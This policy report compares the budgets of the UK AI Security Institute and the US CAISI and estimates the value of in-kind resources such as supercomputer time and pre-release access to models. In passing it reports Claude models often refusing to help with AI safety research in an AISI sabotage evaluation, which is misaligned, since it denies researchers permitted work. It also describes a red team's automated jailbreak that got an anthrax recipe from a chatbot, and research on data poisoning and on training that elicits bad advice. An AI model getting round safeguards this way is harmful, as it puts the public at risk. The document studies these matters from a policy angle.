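# Public AI safety capacity that safety institute budgets do not show

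## What a safety institute's budget records and what it leaves out

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and failures, and researches how to test them well. Britain and the United States each set one up in late 2023. The British body, first called the AI Safety Institute, became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The American body was also first called the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. This report calls it CAISI throughout.

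Critics who think governments underinvest in AI safety often point to how much money safety institutes receive. The newspaper Mint, for example, compared AISI, which got £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, with the American centre, which gets $10 million a year. These figures are budget lines, the sums that a legislature or ministry assigns to an institute by name. Both institutes also use in-kind resources, which they don't pay for, such as computer time or an engineer whose salary another agency pays. The strength of the critics' case depends partly on what those resources are worth.

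### What the two institutes do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests leading models before and after their public release, briefs ministers and allied governments on what the models can do, and does its own research. The research subjects it lists include how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks, how well companies' safeguards against misuse work, whether systems behave as their developers intend, and whether they could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. It gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, for outside researchers to use, and funds outside work through grants. It has more than 100 technical staff.

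The American centre's careers page, which already uses the new name CAISSI, describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the director of NIST. It has six small teams. Two measure what models could contribute to cyberattacks and to chemical or biological weapons. Another assesses American and foreign systems and works with the leading companies on tests before release. The rest study the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), measure how AI performs in real workplaces, and manage agreements with companies and universities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, from standards work to national security evaluations. Companies take part voluntarily. At the end of September 2026, the careers page listed all six teams as not hiring.

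The two bodies have come to differ in standing as well as size. Two former officials described a request that the American centre's leaders report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The centre had no permanent leader by then and had stopped publishing its research. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

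### What the budget lines add up to

DSIT (2025), in its research and development plans to 2029/30, gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. The £240 million reported in the press is the total for those four later years, although Mint's wording makes it sound like extra money on top of an annual budget. The plans cut AISI's funding by 9% in cash from April 2026 and then hold it flat, so inflation will slowly reduce its value further. DSIT describes the money as enough to maintain current operations, and cautions that all the figures are a guide and may not match what it eventually spends. AISI's website still gives £66 million per financial year.

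HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October, and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget four days later. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the promise followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Neither the Treasury's entry for AISI nor the breakdown in *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade body techUK, gives the years covered by the £120 million. AISI's annual budget line depends on those years. If the money covers the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the line rises from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it also covers the current year, the line rises to £90 million. If AISI spent it all in one year, the line would be £180 million that year and return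 to £60 million the next.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Unless the fund waives repayment, the loan lets CAISI spend more now but leaves it with less later. CAISI also works with other NIST teams on voluntary standards, so some of the US government's work on measuring AI happens elsewhere in NIST and isn't covered by the $10 million.

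Whether the loan counts changes the comparison between the two countries considerably. At about $1.33 to the pound, the sum comes out as follows.

| AISI's budget line | In dollars | Compared with CAISI's $10m appropriation | Compared with $15m, including half the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66m (2025/26) | $88m | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60m (2026/27, before the extra £120m) | $80m | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |

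Published comparisons vary accordingly. ABC News gave CAISI about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which fits the £60 million line and leaves out the loan. Transformer gave AISI almost six times CAISI's funding, which fits £66 million with the loan included. Both are correct for the figures they use. The loan gives CAISI $5 million a year, a trivial amount in either government's accounts, but it cuts the ratio by a third because CAISI's budget is so small. The same arithmetic applies to other resources the budget lines omit. An in-kind resource worth $10 million a year would cut the ratio from 8.8 to 4.4 if it went to CAISI, but raise it only to 9.8 if it went to AISI.

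Members of Congress have tried to raise CAISI's funding. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre, more than AISI's £66 million. It would also move CAISI out of NIST, but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Transformer reported that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because it would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats accept. A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, passed the House science committee in the last week of June 2026 with a figure of $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule bars bills from allotting an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations, which was $20 million for CAISI. Authorisation only permits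 the funding, and a separate appropriations act must supply the money. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expected that under the bill CAISI would do roughly what it does now, slightly better and slightly more of it. The bill would also write the centre's duties into law for the first time, making the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish. OpenAI has also called for more funding.

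### Five kinds of resource outside the line

Budget comparisons miss at least five kinds of resources. The first is time on public supercomputers, to which AISI has priority access. The second is pre-deployment access (permission to test a model before its public release), which AI companies grant to both institutes. The third is staff lent by other agencies, called a secondment in Britain and a detail in the US government. The fourth is help from universities and other partner organisations, which design tests, run them or supply expertise, sometimes with their own funding. The fifth is testing of AI models that defence and intelligence agencies pay for, since this spending does not appear in a safety institute's accounts.

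Computer time, model access and borrowed staff make the institute itself more capable. A test that an intelligence agency runs for its own purposes adds to what the government as a whole can do, but may not help the institute.

### Two claims about underinvestment

People who say that governments underinvest in AI safety may mean either of two things, and the in-kind resources bear on them differently.

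One possible complaint about the budget of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is that safety gets too small a share of the public money that goes to AI. In Britain, the size of that share depends heavily on the total chosen for comparison. AISI's £240 million is about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion research budget of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for 2026/27 to 2029/30. The National Measurement System, which looks after the country's measurement standards, gets £558 million over the same years. AISI's share is much larger, at 12%, when compared with the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing and adopting AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that AISI's money came out of that £2 billion, and Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the same four years. It also includes up to £500 million for the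 Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies and so may get about twice as much as AISI. In February 2026, the government announced that its main research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), would put £1.6 billion directly into AI over four years. That is nearly seven times AISI's allocation, although some of it may pay for safety research at universities.

The share spent on safety depends just as much on what counts as safety. By techUK's count, the government's autumn 2026 AI package came to more than £700 million, of which more than £415 million, or close to 60%, was labelled AI security. AISI's £120 million is about 17% of the package. Most of the difference is money for biological surveillance and cyber defence, where the government uses AI as a tool or protects itself against attackers who have it.

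People may instead mean that the institutes cannot do the testing that governments ask of them. This capacity claim depends on whether an institute has enough resources for its task, which its share of spending cannot show. An institute with 1% of a huge budget could have all the staff and computers it needs, while one with half of a tiny budget could have too few.

The evidence for the capacity claim is stronger in the American case, though ambiguous. CAISI has seventeen tasks and, according to Transformer, less than a third of AISI's staff. Transformer also reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their recent models, GPT-5.6 and the Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds AI safety work, so it is naturally sympathetic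 to calls for more money, but its budget figures agree with DSIT's. CAISI may have too little money to find vulnerabilities, or it may have found some and passed them to the government or the companies without anyone publishing them.

CAISI could receive several times its current budget, or any amount of free computer time, and still have little effect, because no law obliges a federal agency or an AI company to listen to its technical staff, whom many in Washington regard as among the best in the government. The Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable under export controls in 2026. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its head met Anthropic's technical people, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision, which White House advisers and cabinet members were fighting over.

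In-kind resources therefore help to answer the capacity claim only if the institute can use them. The share claim depends only on how much the government paid for them, whether or not they are useful.

### Putting a price on free things

The usual way to price an in-kind resource is by its replacement cost, which is what the institute would have to pay on the market for something it now gets free. For a lent engineer, this is the salary, pension and overheads of a comparable recruit. For computer time, it is the hours used multiplied by a commercial provider's hourly rate.

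The British package of October 2026 contains a large example outside AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits, or prepaid use of their models, to the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, whose own funding is £100 million. The replacement cost of the credits may be much lower than their face value. If the lab would have bought only half as much use of the models with its own money, the full £200 million in credits would replace £100 million of spending, and the rest would be a bonus of uncertain value. The credits also cost the companies less than their face value if, as is generally the case, running a model costs its owner less than the price it charges customers. The credits add to the lab's capacity, but they are not public money, so they don't raise the share of government spending that goes to safety.

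Estimating replacement cost also requires a market, which exists for cloud computing and engineers. No one sells governments an intelligence agency's classified knowledge or the right to test an unreleased model, so any price put on these is a guess. They still have value, and may be the resources an institute could least do without.

### Sums that cannot be added

Budget figures can also be hard to add together because they cover different periods. In its summary of the 2025 Spending Review, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University and £240 million for AISI. The sum of these figures and AISI's £66 million a year, more than £1 billion, would be a poor measure of AI safety capacity. The £66 million covers one year, the £240 million covers the next four, and the £750 million buys a machine that will serve scientists at every British university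 for years after the purchase.

Before anyone can add such sums they have to convert them to the same unit, which is most naturally pounds per year. A pledge over several years is divided by the number of years. For a machine, the annual value to one user is

*V* = *s* × (*K*/*L* + *R*),

where *K* is the purchase cost, *L* the number of years the machine stays in service, *R* its yearly running cost and *s* the share of its time that the user gets. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a £750 million machine lasts five years, that running costs are left aside, and that a safety institute uses 2% of it. The institute's benefit is then £3 million a year, which is one part in 250 of the headline figure.

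In UK government accounts, a sum labelled "capital" may be ordinary yearly spending on people, so the label alone does not show whether the sum should be spread over the life of an asset. According to Carbon Brief's *UK spending review 2025* (2025), the Spending Review fixed "resource" budgets, which include day-to-day running costs, up to 2028–29, and "capital" budgets up to 2029–30. The capital budget in DSIT's memorandum for 2025 to 2026 includes buildings and equipment, but also the whole of UKRI's £9.2 billion, much of which pays researchers.

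Financial years also differ between countries. Britain's runs from April to March and the American one from October to September, so even the ratio of AISI's budget to CAISI's compares periods that only half overlap.

### Four tests

Whether a resource should be counted at all has to be decided before its price and timing. Four tests help with that decision.

- Purpose: does the resource serve AI safety? Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a £40 million unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, which passes, and a £60 million National Cyber Shield that uses AI agents to defend against ordinary cyberattacks, which mostly does not.
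- Double counting: is the resource already in another total? AISI's £240 million is part of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so a list that adds the two counts AISI twice.
- Control: can the institute direct the resource and keep it? CAISI tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, and a company that tires of the arrangement can leave it.
- Disclosure: do the results reach anyone else? CAISI published its assessments of AI models until June 2026, when the administration stopped it.

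A resource should be left out of the total if it serves a different purpose or has already been counted. These questions usually have yes-or-no answers, but some resources need to be split. AISI's website lists more than £15 million in grants alongside its £66 million a year. Any part of those grants that AISI funds from its own budget is already in the total, so only money from partners would add to it.

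Control and disclosure are matters of degree. A borrowed expert whom the home agency can recall next month is useful, but less so than a permanent member of staff, and an institute cannot plan a three-year research programme around the loan. Disclosure is harder to judge because secrecy sometimes has good reasons. A full account of how a model helps with a cyberattack, for example, would be useful to attackers. A finding does not have to be published to meet the test, because a classified finding can still lead to a repair if it reaches the company that built the model or the agency that has to defend against it. If it stays with the people who made it, the government has paid for an evaluation that makes nobody else safer.

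## Supercomputer time for the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing power through two government programmes. One is the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers designed for AI. The other is the exascale programme, a plan for a machine that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. AISI lists the £1.5 billion next to its budget of £66 million a year, but the larger figure is roughly what the government planned in 2023 to spend on computers for scientists and companies across Britain. AISI gets a share of the time on these computers, and the government has not published how large that share is.

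### Where the £1.5 billion came from

Ministers raised the figure in stages during 2023. In March they promised £900 million for an exascale machine and the AIRR, according to Coveney and Highfield's *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024). The AIRR's share was £100 million. On 1 November, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government tripled that to £300 million, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. Three weeks later the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, added £500 million over two years to expand the AIRR, which DSIT's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023) presented as help for researchers and start-ups. The Treasury then put total planned investment in compute at "more than £1.5 billion", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Autumn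 statement*. The parts add up to £1.6 billion: £800 million for the exascale machine, £300 million for the first phase of the AIRR and £500 million for its expansion.

The promise of priority came before the £1.6 billion figure. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, the press release of 1 November, gave priority on the AIRR's machines to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up that spring to study the most advanced models. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute almost immediately, and DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) transferred the promise to the institute. Neither document specified an amount of computer time, and both promised priority on the AIRR, which made up only half of the eventual total. AISI's website adds the exascale programme, which made up the other half.

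### What happened to the exascale machine

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 shelved £1.3 billion of these plans within weeks. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* first reported the decision, which covered the £800 million exascale machine at Edinburgh University and the £500 million AIRR expansion. DSIT said the previous government had never set aside money for either. The first £300 million went ahead because the government had already distributed it, The Herald reported. The shelved plans made up about four-fifths of the money behind the £1.5 billion claim.

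The science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that November that the exascale project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). He was defending an unpopular cut, but this was also a fair description of the accounts, because the project had been promised without funding. Whatever priority AISI had on the machine therefore gave it no computing time.

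The government restored the funding in a different form in 2025. The Spending Review in June committed up to £750 million to a supercomputer at Edinburgh, and in July DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) planned to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030. More than £1 billion of this is for the AIRR, whose capacity is supposed to grow twentyfold. The Edinburgh machine should start work in 2027 and replace ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer. DSIT says the new machine would rank among the five most powerful in the world as of 2025, and expects it to do scientific modelling and simulation as well as AI.

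The £1.5 billion on AISI's website is therefore accurate again as a figure for planned spending, and a little low. But much of that spending is on machines that don't exist yet. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the two original AIRR machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, will have cost about £350 million by 2030, less than a quarter of the £1.5 billion.

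### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI is by far the larger of the two, with 5,448 Nvidia chips to Dawn's 1,024 Intel chips. Each Nvidia chip combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of processor that does most of the calculation in AI. In November 2025 Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful supercomputer in the world, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*.

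AI safety was one of the reasons for building Isambard-AI. University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, which contains the grant terms, commits the university to supporting research on the risks of the most advanced AI, "particularly AI safety", and names the Taskforce among the public bodies that the machine should serve. It also names universities and non-profit research organisations. Most of the projects that the university advertises are unrelated to AI safety, such as modelling proteins involved in heart disease, mapping air pollution and spotting signs of sickness in cattle. By the purpose test, AISI's share of the machine counts towards safety capacity, but most of the rest does not.

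AISI also had to wait for its supercomputer time. The government said in 2023 that the AIRR's machines would be running from summer 2024. In July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn was offering early users about 400 chips, according to a minister's answer of April 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A first phase of Isambard-AI, which the grant terms put at 168 chips, opened to early users in late 2024, and the full machine took its first ordinary users in August 2025. So for the first 21 months of AISI's existence, its priority access covered at best a small fraction of the promised capacity.

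### How users get time

The AIRR awards time in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. If all 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI ran all year, they would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours (5,448 × 8,760). The minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in a February 2026 answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the AIRR is free to its users.

Most users have to apply. UKRI runs calls of different sizes. Its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route for beginners, and its *AIRR compute opportunity* covers larger science projects. An open call that the UK government closed in July 2026 had the largest project limit. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes a separate arrangement for start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI Unit.

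| Route | Most that one project can get (GPU-hours) | Period | Share of a year's capacity on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for first-time users | 10,000 | 3 months | 0.02% |
| Rapid Access, for small companies | 20,000 | 3 months | 0.04% |
| Innovator, for larger projects | 150,000 | 6 months | 0.3% |
| AI for Science | 1,000,000 | 6 months | 2.1% |
| Open call, closed July 2026 | 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | 2.9% |
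| Sovereign AI start-ups | 1,000,000 | not stated | 2.1% |

Although many people could apply to the Innovator call, UKRI budgeted only about 2 million GPU-hours for it across both machines, enough for thirteen projects of the maximum size.

Demand far exceeds supply. In June 2026, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI could not supply that much in sixteen months, even with no other users. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the time available to its companies. As of April, Isambard-AI had gained no chips since its launch, so the extra hours must have come from other users unless they are on a different machine. Some may be on Zenith, which UKRI's latest Gateway call lists alongside Isambard-AI in place of Dawn.

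### What "priority" means

The 2023 promise could have meant that AISI's jobs would go to the front of the queue, which would help a lot when the machine was busy but not when it was idle. It could also have meant that AISI would get a fixed share of the machine, which it could plan around but not exceed.

In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT divided the AIRR into a general track, a track for scientific missions such as fusion and medical research, and dedicated tracks for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. Researchers on the first two tracks compete for time. DSIT guarantees time to AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, and each decides how to use it "according to its specific operational needs". The roadmap says AISI would use its time to test AI models, deliberately try to make them misbehave, and analyse risks from advanced AI.

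DSIT did not say how big AISI's track is. Narayan's answer of April 2026 gave the number of chips in each machine on three dates but not who used them, which the question had not asked. Under the roadmap, the government can also redirect the AIRR to urgent needs such as public health threats. AISI might gain computing time this way in a security crisis or lose it in a pandemic.

Still, supercomputer time does better on the control test than a borrowed expert whose employer can recall them. AISI can move hours between projects without asking permission, and can even give them away. In September 2026 a team led from Geodesic Research, an independent research group, thanked AISI for granting it access to Isambard-AI. If the total already includes AISI's share of the machine, time it gives to outside researchers should not be counted again as a contribution from partners.

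Security rules limit what AISI can do on Isambard-AI. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), a paper on the machine's security design, explains that it has to support AISI's mission as well as open academic research, and that only Official, the lowest of the British government's three security classifications, applies to it. AISI would have to do any work involving Secret material, such as some details of weapons, somewhere else.

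### Which work needs a public machine

How much AISI needs Isambard-AI depends on who holds a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The makers of the leading closed models keep the weights on servers they control, so AISI sends these models questions or tasks over the internet and the company's chips do the calculation. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough chips can run, inspect or retrain those models.

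*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, spring 2026) tested four closed models: GPT-5 and three Claude models, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The study never mentions Isambard-AI, but the news site AI Tech Connect presented it as the first public result of AISI moving its research to that machine, and praised the machine for freeing AISI from dependence on the companies it tests.

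Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, and the team gave it chances to sabotage AI safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models tested, also acted as the evaluator throughout, playing the human users and making up the results of the tested model's tool calls. To make the simulation realistic, the team intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to Anthropic's servers, and copied their format. The team found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety research. Nearly all the heavy computation in such a study happens on the companies' servers, so the study is little evidence of how AISI uses public machines.

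AISI depends on the companies for access to their models in this sort of work. The team could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not that of GPT-5, and in one comparison they had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because the preview was unavailable. More time on Isambard-AI would not have solved either problem.

The Geodesic study is a much better example of work that needs a large public machine. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn useful habits from flawed training data without learning the bad ones. They took an open Nvidia model with 120 billion weights and trained it on 600 million tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one). Half of these came from invented documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a specially marked context. The other half was text the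 model had seen before, included to keep it from forgetting what it knew. They then used 200,000 examples to teach the model to hold a conversation. Finally, they trained it on thousands of conversations in which an assistant gave dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, always inside the marked context.

Outside that context, the treated model gave bad answers to 21% of questions like those in the dangerous data, compared with 49% for a model trained without the invented documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The technique did no better than a simpler one, in which the researchers tell the model during training that they want bad advice, and it did not work reliably on smaller and larger models of the same family. These results are modest, but the experiment required changing the model's weights, which nobody can do by sending questions to a company's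 server.

AISI researchers do this kind of work too. Some of them co-wrote *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which is about attackers who plant harmful text in a model's training data. The team thanked the operators of Isambard-AI and Baskerville, an academic system outside the AIRR on which they trained and tested one family of models. Any estimate based on Isambard-AI alone will therefore leave out some of the public computer time used for AISI's research, though probably not much.

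Interpretability research, which looks for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal calculations, also needs the weights. Fine-tuning, or extra training for a particular purpose, can sometimes be done without them. Some companies sell it as a service for closed models, but they decide what customers may change and see.

Running an open model takes far less computer time than training one. A model with 120 billion weights takes up 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits easily on one unit of Isambard-AI, which has four chips and about 864 gigabytes of memory. Running that unit all year would use about 35,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.1% of the machine's capacity. AISI would need several units to run thousands of long tests on an open model, but it would need millions of GPU-hours only if it trained large models regularly.

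### What the time is worth

AISI's share of Isambard-AI is unpublished, so any estimate of its price rests on assumptions. If AISI gets a tenth of the machine, or 4.77 million GPU-hours a year, and a commercial provider would charge £2 per GPU-hour, replacing that share would cost about £9.5 million a year. Other assumptions give very different results.

| AISI's share of Isambard-AI | GPU-hours a year | Value at £1 an hour | Value at £2 an hour | Value at £3 an hour |
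|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48 million | £0.5m | £1.0m | £1.4m |
| 3% | 1.43 million | £1.4m | £2.9m | £4.3m |
| 10% | 4.77 million | £4.8m | £9.5m | £14.3m |
| 25% | 11.9 million | £11.9m | £23.9m | £35.8m |

The estimate depends more on AISI's share of the machine than on the hourly price of a chip, because rental prices for similar chips probably fall within a fairly narrow range, while the share could be almost anything. The largest single project in the 2026 open call could get about 3%, and it would be surprising if DSIT guaranteed a whole institute less than that. A 10% share would equal nearly five of the largest awards to start-ups. It would also give each of AISI's hundred or so technical staff about five chips running day and night, which is a lot for an institute where many people test closed models or do not train models at all. A quarter of the machine looks unlikely with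 so many other users waiting. My tentative best guess is between 3% and 10%, or roughly £3 million to £10 million a year at £2 per chip per hour.

These values are upper estimates in one respect, because they assume every chip is busy all year, while real machines stop for maintenance and have gaps between jobs. If Isambard-AI is busy 80% of the time, every figure in the table falls by a fifth. As with the AI Biosecurity Lab's credits, replacement cost may also exceed what the time is worth to AISI.

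Computing time on Isambard-AI costs taxpayers less than the market price. The government put £225 million into the machine, and the grant terms cover hardware, electricity, security and staff for five years of operation. If the £225 million pays for all of that, the machine costs £45 million a year, or about 94p per GPU-hour at full use. If the whole £350 million for the two AIRR machines went to Isambard-AI, the cost would still be only £1.47 per GPU-hour. A tenth of the machine therefore costs the government between £4.5 million and £7 million a year, although AISI would have to pay about £9.5 million a year to replace it. The government's cost is the relevant figure for the share claim, and the replacement cost is the relevant figure for the capacity claim.

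At £9.5 million a year, AISI's supercomputer time is worth about 0.6% of the £1.5 billion headline figure, and five years of it about 3%. AISI would have to use all of Isambard-AI for nearly sixteen years to reach £1.5 billion at £2 an hour. But the £9.5 million would add about 16% to AISI's £60 million budget line.

That proportion could grow. DSIT expects annual investment in the expansion to pass £300 million in 2029, and a tenth of that would be £30 million, half of AISI's current budget line. But DSIT guaranteed AISI access and did not promise it a constant share. If AISI's track is a fixed number of GPU-hours, the expansion will mostly benefit other users, and the hours will lose value as chips get cheaper.

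### Whether the American centre has anything similar

The United States has public machines that could be used in the same way. Since 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on computers that federal agencies and companies contribute. The Energy Department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers at its national laboratories. CAISI may get time on some of these machines through particular projects, but it has no publicly announced equivalent of AISI's dedicated track.

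If AISI gets a tenth of the computing time on Isambard-AI, that share is worth about $12.7 million a year, more than the $10 million that Congress appropriates for CAISI. Counting it would raise AISI's budget from 8 to about 9.2 times CAISI's appropriation.

CAISI can do much of its work without a supercomputer. Like AISI, it tests closed models on the companies' servers, and it could run a large open model, including a Chinese one, on four rented chips for a year for about $93,000 at the same assumed price. Research that retrains models takes more computing. A million GPU-hours, the most that a single British start-up can get from the Sovereign AI Unit, would cost CAISI about $2.7 million, more than a quarter of its appropriation.

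## Access to unreleased models

However much computing power an institute has, it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Before a company releases a closed model, only its staff and a few invited outsiders, including AISI and CAISI, can use it. The companies invite the two institutes voluntarily, and no published account of the arrangements mentions a fee, so the access appears in neither institute's budget.

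### What the companies supply

The most valuable thing a company supplies is access to a model before its public release. The institute tells the company what it finds, ideally early enough for the company to make changes before then.

Companies also supply versions of a model with its protections weakened or removed. A released model usually has at least two protections, which are training to refuse dangerous requests and separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions or answers. If a protected model refuses to explain how to break into a company's network, the tester learns that the protections worked, but not whether the model could have explained it. To measure that ability, the tester needs the protections off. A thorough evaluation uses both versions, because attackers may find a way round the protections.

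A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express described how AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, tested a protected chatbot. The chatbot refused when the team asked for the ingredients of anthrax. The team then used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated questions and prompts, until the chatbot gave a list of materials and a recipe for making the weapon at home. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

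Tests like these use a lot of computing on the company's servers. A company may give the institute credits or not bill it. Neither institute publishes how much of its usage is free. If AISI pays for some of it, that cost is already in its £60 million budget line, and adding it again would count it twice.

Finally, the company contributes the time of its engineers, who have to set up the special versions, repair them when they fail and go through the findings with the testers. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and then get back to the team.

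AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. They have to infer from a model's behaviour, for example, whether it saw a test question during training, which the company could check in its own records.

### CAISI's agreements

The American centre, CAISI, signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the AI Action Plan and the directives of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Since it described the three agreements as new, the renegotiated ones were probably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* identifies them as the deals with the other three companies.

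The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. CAISI says developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The most sensitive questions require those facilities, because an evaluator testing whether a model can fill the gaps in a weapon design has to know the design and can't type it into an ordinary commercial service.

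By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024, and some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. At that rate, its present appropriation would provide about $400,000 per evaluation if it spent money on nothing else, but it has many other tasks. The count includes tests done after release as well as before, and CAISI did not say how many models were tested. Forty evaluations could mean one thorough test of each of 40 models or five narrow checks on each of eight.

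Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three agreements without explaining why. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that its testing had continued as before. The removal therefore probably reflects the administration's attitude to publicity more than a change in access, but it also makes the terms harder for outsiders to check.

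### AISI's terms

AISI also works under voluntary agreements, and it has announced a new memorandum on research with Google DeepMind. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. In a reply published by Parallel Parliament, the minister said the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested.

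| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Timing | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Models with weakened safeguards | Supplied frequently | Supplied in at least some cases |
| Classified testing | Covered by the agreements | No public terms |
| Information about training | No public terms | None, according to the New York Times |
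| Number of evaluations | More than 40 by May 2026 | No running commentary |
| Home country of the main developers | Same as the institute's | Foreign |

Voluntary access has had gaps from the start. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, some leading developers agreed to testing, but *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reported that the House of Commons science committee had found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. Naming was about the strongest sanction available, since AISI had, and still has, no power to compel anyone.

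### What the testing has produced

A company publishes a system card alongside a model to describe how it tested the model and what risks it found. The cards sometimes credit outside testers, which makes them one of the few places where the public can see an institute's work on an unreleased model. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is the most direct public comparison of what the two institutes do with their access.

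The cards are better evidence about AISI than about CAISI. A company has little reason to credit a government tester with breaking its safeguards unless the tester did so. A missing credit is harder to interpret, because the company decides what goes into the card and could not describe a finding that CAISI made in a classified facility. Some of CAISI's work also measures what a model can do, which doesn't give the company a vulnerability to repair. Still, lack of access can't explain CAISI's absence from the cards if it had already completed more than 40 evaluations. The likelier causes are CAISI's smaller staff, a different choice of tests and, since June, the administration's ban on publishing its assessments.

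*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites DSIT's annual report for the claim that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

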